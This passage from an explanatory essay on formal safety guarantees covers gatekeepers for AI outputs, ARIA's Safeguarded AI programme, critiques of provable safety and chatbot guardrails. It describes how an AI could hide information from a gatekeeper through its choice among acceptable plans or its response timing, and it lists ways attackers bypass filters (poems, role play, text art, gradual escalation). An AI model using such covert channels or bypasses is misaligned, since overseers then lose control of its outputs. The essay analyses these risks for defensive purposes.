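Reed and colleagues can prove properties of every state in a region because they have recordings of the full state and can describe the unsafe regions mathematically. Nobody has a list of state variables for the liquid in a bowl of soup, or a formula for the states that lead to a spill. Latent safety filters learn from labelled images instead, so they can handle tasks on real robots that the proofs don't cover.

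Labels can show that an encoder merges safe and unsafe situations, as it did with the block in the maze, but they can't rule this out for situations nobody recorded. To prove that no unsafe state shares a code with a safe one, researchers would still need a description of all the relevant states, which they hoped to avoid by learning the variables.

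## Does the approach extend to general-purpose AI systems?

A drone controller steers one kind of machine, and an engineer can define what counts as a crash. A general-purpose AI system, such as a large language model that answers questions, writes software and operates other programs, doesn't control a single machine that engineers could model, and it could do harm in many unrelated ways. Some researchers still think engineers could use such a system under formal guarantees by checking its outputs instead of how it works.

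### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees built from three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. The world model should include every future effect relevant to the specification, if possible as an overapproximation.

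Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in powerful systems. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. The researchers compare the situation to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

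The proposal requires checking the AI's outputs, not analysing the AI itself. Nora Ammann explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the outputs go to a *gatekeeper* before they can affect the world, and the gatekeeper lets them through only if they provably meet the specification.

Suppose an AI schedules car chargers on a power line that can carry 100 megawatts, and all other demand on the line will be between 60 and 85 megawatts. To check a plan, the gatekeeper only has to add the planned charging to 85, even if the AI has a trillion parameters. It accepts a plan to charge at 12 megawatts, because the total can't exceed 97, and rejects a plan to charge at 20, because the total could reach 105.

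For harder problems, the AI would have to supply a proof along with its plan, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The AI could also output a small controller, which engineers could verify with the closed-loop methods described earlier. If that is too difficult, Ammann suggests checking only that a simple backup controller could still bring the system back to a safe state after the next step or two.

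An AI might also hide a message in an acceptable plan. If 1,024 charging plans meet the specification, the choice among them can carry log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical problems have just one acceptable solution, so Ammann also considers a looser limit on the number of bits. A reader commented on the post that the time the AI takes to answer could carry information too.

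### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA originally wanted the programme to end with a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid. The AI would have to perform better than existing operations and be more robust.

In November 2025 the programme cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and shifted its focus to cybersecurity.

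Another reason for the change, Ammann writes in the new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), is that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann now directs the programme, which is due to end in late 2027. By December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system.

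Software suits this approach better than a power grid does, because a program's code defines most of what it will do. In HACMS, an earlier US programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Even so, a proof about code depends on the assumption that the processor runs the code correctly.

Some of the programme's projects on physical systems are continuing. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes one that trains AI agents to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid. The project aims to create test problems and a software platform, then extend the platform to work with a gatekeeper. Its main outputs so far are a training method that accounts for the limits of the electricity network, and a study of how AI data centres could help stabilise the grid by limiting their power use. PSAL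 Oxford doesn't describe either as formally verified.

Another project concerns medicine supplies. Its team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and begun working with industrial partners. These are useful preparations, but neither project has reported a general-purpose AI running a grid or supply chain under a proved guarantee.

Theoretical guarantees are hard to get for power grids even with narrower AI. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), which combines a learned grid controller with a safety shield, explains that methods with such guarantees are hard to apply directly because the possible actions are discrete and combine in so many ways. For example, 40 switches that can each be open or closed have about a trillion possible combinations.

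### Too many variables

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that large AI models are far too big to verify. Even one with a few billion parameters is well beyond existing tools. Treating its floating-point numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the proof, but the conclusions might not hold for the program that actually runs.

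Ammann largely agrees, and so does Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors. That is why they want to check outputs. But Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem to showing that the world model is accurate enough.

The world model can also have too many variables. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) considers how to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless. Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

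Ammann replies that a safety proof doesn't need such precision. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This means looking at pairs of proteins and a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a whole body. The gatekeeper would refuse every doubtful case, including some useful gene therapies. (Ammann acknowledges that a full system of this kind is beyond current capabilities.)

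Like treating omitted variables as disturbances, this reply reduces the dimension by accepting some false alarms, but only after someone has chosen a narrow property. A test for viral entry wouldn't cover the harm DNA could do if someone inserted it directly into a person's cells, a possibility Dickson points out.

Omohundro proposes a simpler gatekeeper that lets a DNA synthesis machine make only sequences on an approved list. Proving that the machine obeys the list requires no biology. But a biosafety board has to decide which sequences belong on the list, and no proof about the machine can show that the board chose correctly.

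### No agreed specification

For some harms, nobody knows which variables to include in the model. Dickson gives the example of proving that a chatbot will never misinform anyone. A user might post its answer on social media, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so the developer can't tell whose beliefs to model. It's also unclear what should count as misinformation, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context.

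More computing power wouldn't solve this. A drone has too many state variables for a grid, but engineers know what the variables are and can define a collision. For misinformation, nobody has a list of variables or an agreed definition of the unsafe set.

Ammann accepts that the method is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular people do. It may still work where individual differences average out. For example, a grid operator can forecast the electricity demand of a million homes without predicting when each person will boil a kettle.

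Averages are less reliable when people react to one another. If depositors hear that others are withdrawing, many may do the same, and a bank that was safe under ordinary withdrawals can fail within days. A model of the bank therefore has to include what depositors believe about each other, which is much harder to measure than a car's position. Laws and institutions can also change in response to an AI, so a model fitted to their past behaviour may stop applying.

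### An inaccurate model

Even with a clear specification, a proof holds only for the world model. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally checked its landing software for certain internal faults but had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed about 20% of the risk to software. At those rates, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

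Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 45. Engineers can also monitor the system and switch to a safe backup when measurements leave the predicted range.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that useful overapproximations are feasible for these systems, and adds that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The second point is too strong, because the guarantee depends on the model being valid, and a monitor checks whether it still is. However, as with the car on a wet road, the monitor may detect the problem too late.

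Hatfield-Dodds also objects that advocates cite the dangers of general AI to argue that the method is important, but discuss well-understood, closed domains when they argue that it is feasible. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because a proof that an AI's charging plans won't overload a power line doesn't limit what the same AI does when someone else asks it to write malware. Ammann answers that many narrow guarantees could add up, and that secure infrastructure would limit the damage a dangerous AI could do. That would be valuable, but it would protect particular targets without making the AI safe in general.

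A proof may also apply to a different system from the one in use. Dickson notes that someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether a proof applies to the system answering them. Ammann suggests addressing this with cryptographic authentication and hardware that nobody can secretly alter.

The table separates the objections by the kind of difficulty they raise:

| Objection | Main difficulty | Available remedy |
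|---|---|---|
| The AI has too many parameters | dimension | check its outputs |
| A body has too many cells to simulate | dimension | a cautious test for one stated harm |
| Nobody can define misinformation | specification | none yet |
| People respond in unpredictable ways | specification and accuracy | averages, in some cases |
| The model omits part of the world | accuracy | wider bounds, measurement and monitoring |
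| The proof may describe another machine | accuracy | authentication and inspection |

The remedies work best against the problem of high dimension. They usually narrow the question or allow more uncertainty, so the result depends even more on whether the specification and the bounds are right.

### Safe cars under stated assumptions

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* (2024) argues that proofs about the physical world can be useful if engineers state their assumptions and measure how reliable the parts are. The proposed car would run on a verified operating-system kernel. A neural network could drive, but verified software would restrict its commands to those allowed by RSS, the set of driving rules behind the safe gap. Engineers would use ordinary tests to measure how often sensors and brakes fail. Together, these would limit the probability that the car causes a crash.

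Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components each fail with a probability of at most 1/n, and their failures are independent, both fail with a probability of at most 1/n². Two sensors that each miss one obstacle in 10,000 would then both miss only one in 100 million. But if 1% of each sensor's misses happen in fog that blinds both, they both miss about one obstacle in a million, roughly a hundred times as many, and testing each sensor separately wouldn't reveal this.

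The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich raised a related problem in a comment. Reliability tests work well for known hazards, but a car must also notice when it sees something unlike its training data, such as a new kind of scooter. Dietterich thinks this is impossible to guarantee and concludes that "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". He suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring its progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. The post's title now ends with "Modulo Assumptions".

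Another commenter objected that the rules leave out many real causes of accidents, including pedestrians who break them. The post now assumes that no pedestrian steps out away from a crosswalk or does something similar that the car can't avoid. It's unclear whether this would have excluded the woman killed in Tempe, who crossed outside a crosswalk when the car had enough room to stop. Whether a proof covers the most important case can therefore depend on how an assumption is worded, and a proof checker would accept either wording.

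### What changes when proofs become cheap

Proofs used to require a great deal of expert labour, but in 2026 AI systems made them require much less, at least in mathematics. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days (Anthropic, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, November 2026).

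In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, did the work in 24 days and found errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

These results make it much more plausible that engineers could verify large programs and controllers. A small, trusted program can check every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Engineers could ask for a new proof each time they change the software, instead of treating verification as a rare and expensive project. Dalrymple adds that proofs give AI systems useful feedback in training, because a program that must be correct in every case is harder to fake than one that must only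 pass a few tests.

Making proofs easier to produce could also help with reduced models. An AI could propose hundreds of small sets of variables or candidate barrier functions, and a checker could reject every one whose proof fails. This wouldn't make every problem easy, since the hardness results for neural networks apply to any algorithm, including one an AI invents. But many practical problems may be easier than the worst case.

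Dickson expected AI to help with theorem proving but was much more doubtful about modelling and specification. The mathematical results don't settle that doubt. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line (no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2), and its truth doesn't depend on any measurement.

A theorem about a car guarantees safety only if its assumptions hold on the road. An AI might prove the rule for a safe following distance in a second, but the rule assumes a braking limit that may be wrong on a wet road, and the tires' grip can only be found by measurement. Proving theorems faster also doesn't correct a model that leaves out friction.

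Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people then need to check carefully. Suppose an engineer asks for a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets this specification. The engineer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

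AI can help here too, for instance by showing the engineer the empty list before anyone uses the program. Ammann proposes assistants that draft world models and search for surprising cases, with people reviewing the result. This could also reduce the work of modelling, but people would still have to decide which harms to rule out and how much risk to accept.

### Do fixed safeguards always fail?

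Most chatbots rely on guardrails, such as filters that block requests for malware, rather than on proofs. In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof establishes something narrower than the announced claim, which would have ruled out a permanent guarantee for any chatbot with fixed guardrails.

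*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, using statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so for any given n the statement is true for all but finitely many of the prompts that a policy blocks.

Suppose a checker could prove the statement for one of these prompts. A program could search through all possible proofs, find this one and output x. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits when n is a million, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. For large n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits but outputs x, which contradicts the statement. So the checker can't prove the statement for any of these prompts, even though it is true for infinitely many.

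A filter has to recognise harmful prompts, however, which doesn't require computing the length of the shortest program that outputs them. The prompts in the proof also come from the set that the policy already blocks, so the theorem doesn't show that any harmful prompt gets through. A filter that refuses every prompt would withstand all attacks but be useless, so a theorem about practical filters would have to assume that they let ordinary requests through.

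NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating guardrails and limiting the damage when a guardrail fails. This practical advice is still sensible, and the evidence for it comes from experience. Attackers have got past filters with poems, role play, pictures made of text characters and conversations that gradually become harmful.

The theorem doesn't undermine a fixed safety rule for a physical machine. The drone's shield receives only a distance, a speed and a proposed command, so no wording can change its decision. To defeat the shield, an attacker would have to falsify the measurements or alter the drone or the shield. A language filter has no comparable rule, because nobody has found a few measurable quantities that separate harmful requests from harmless ones.
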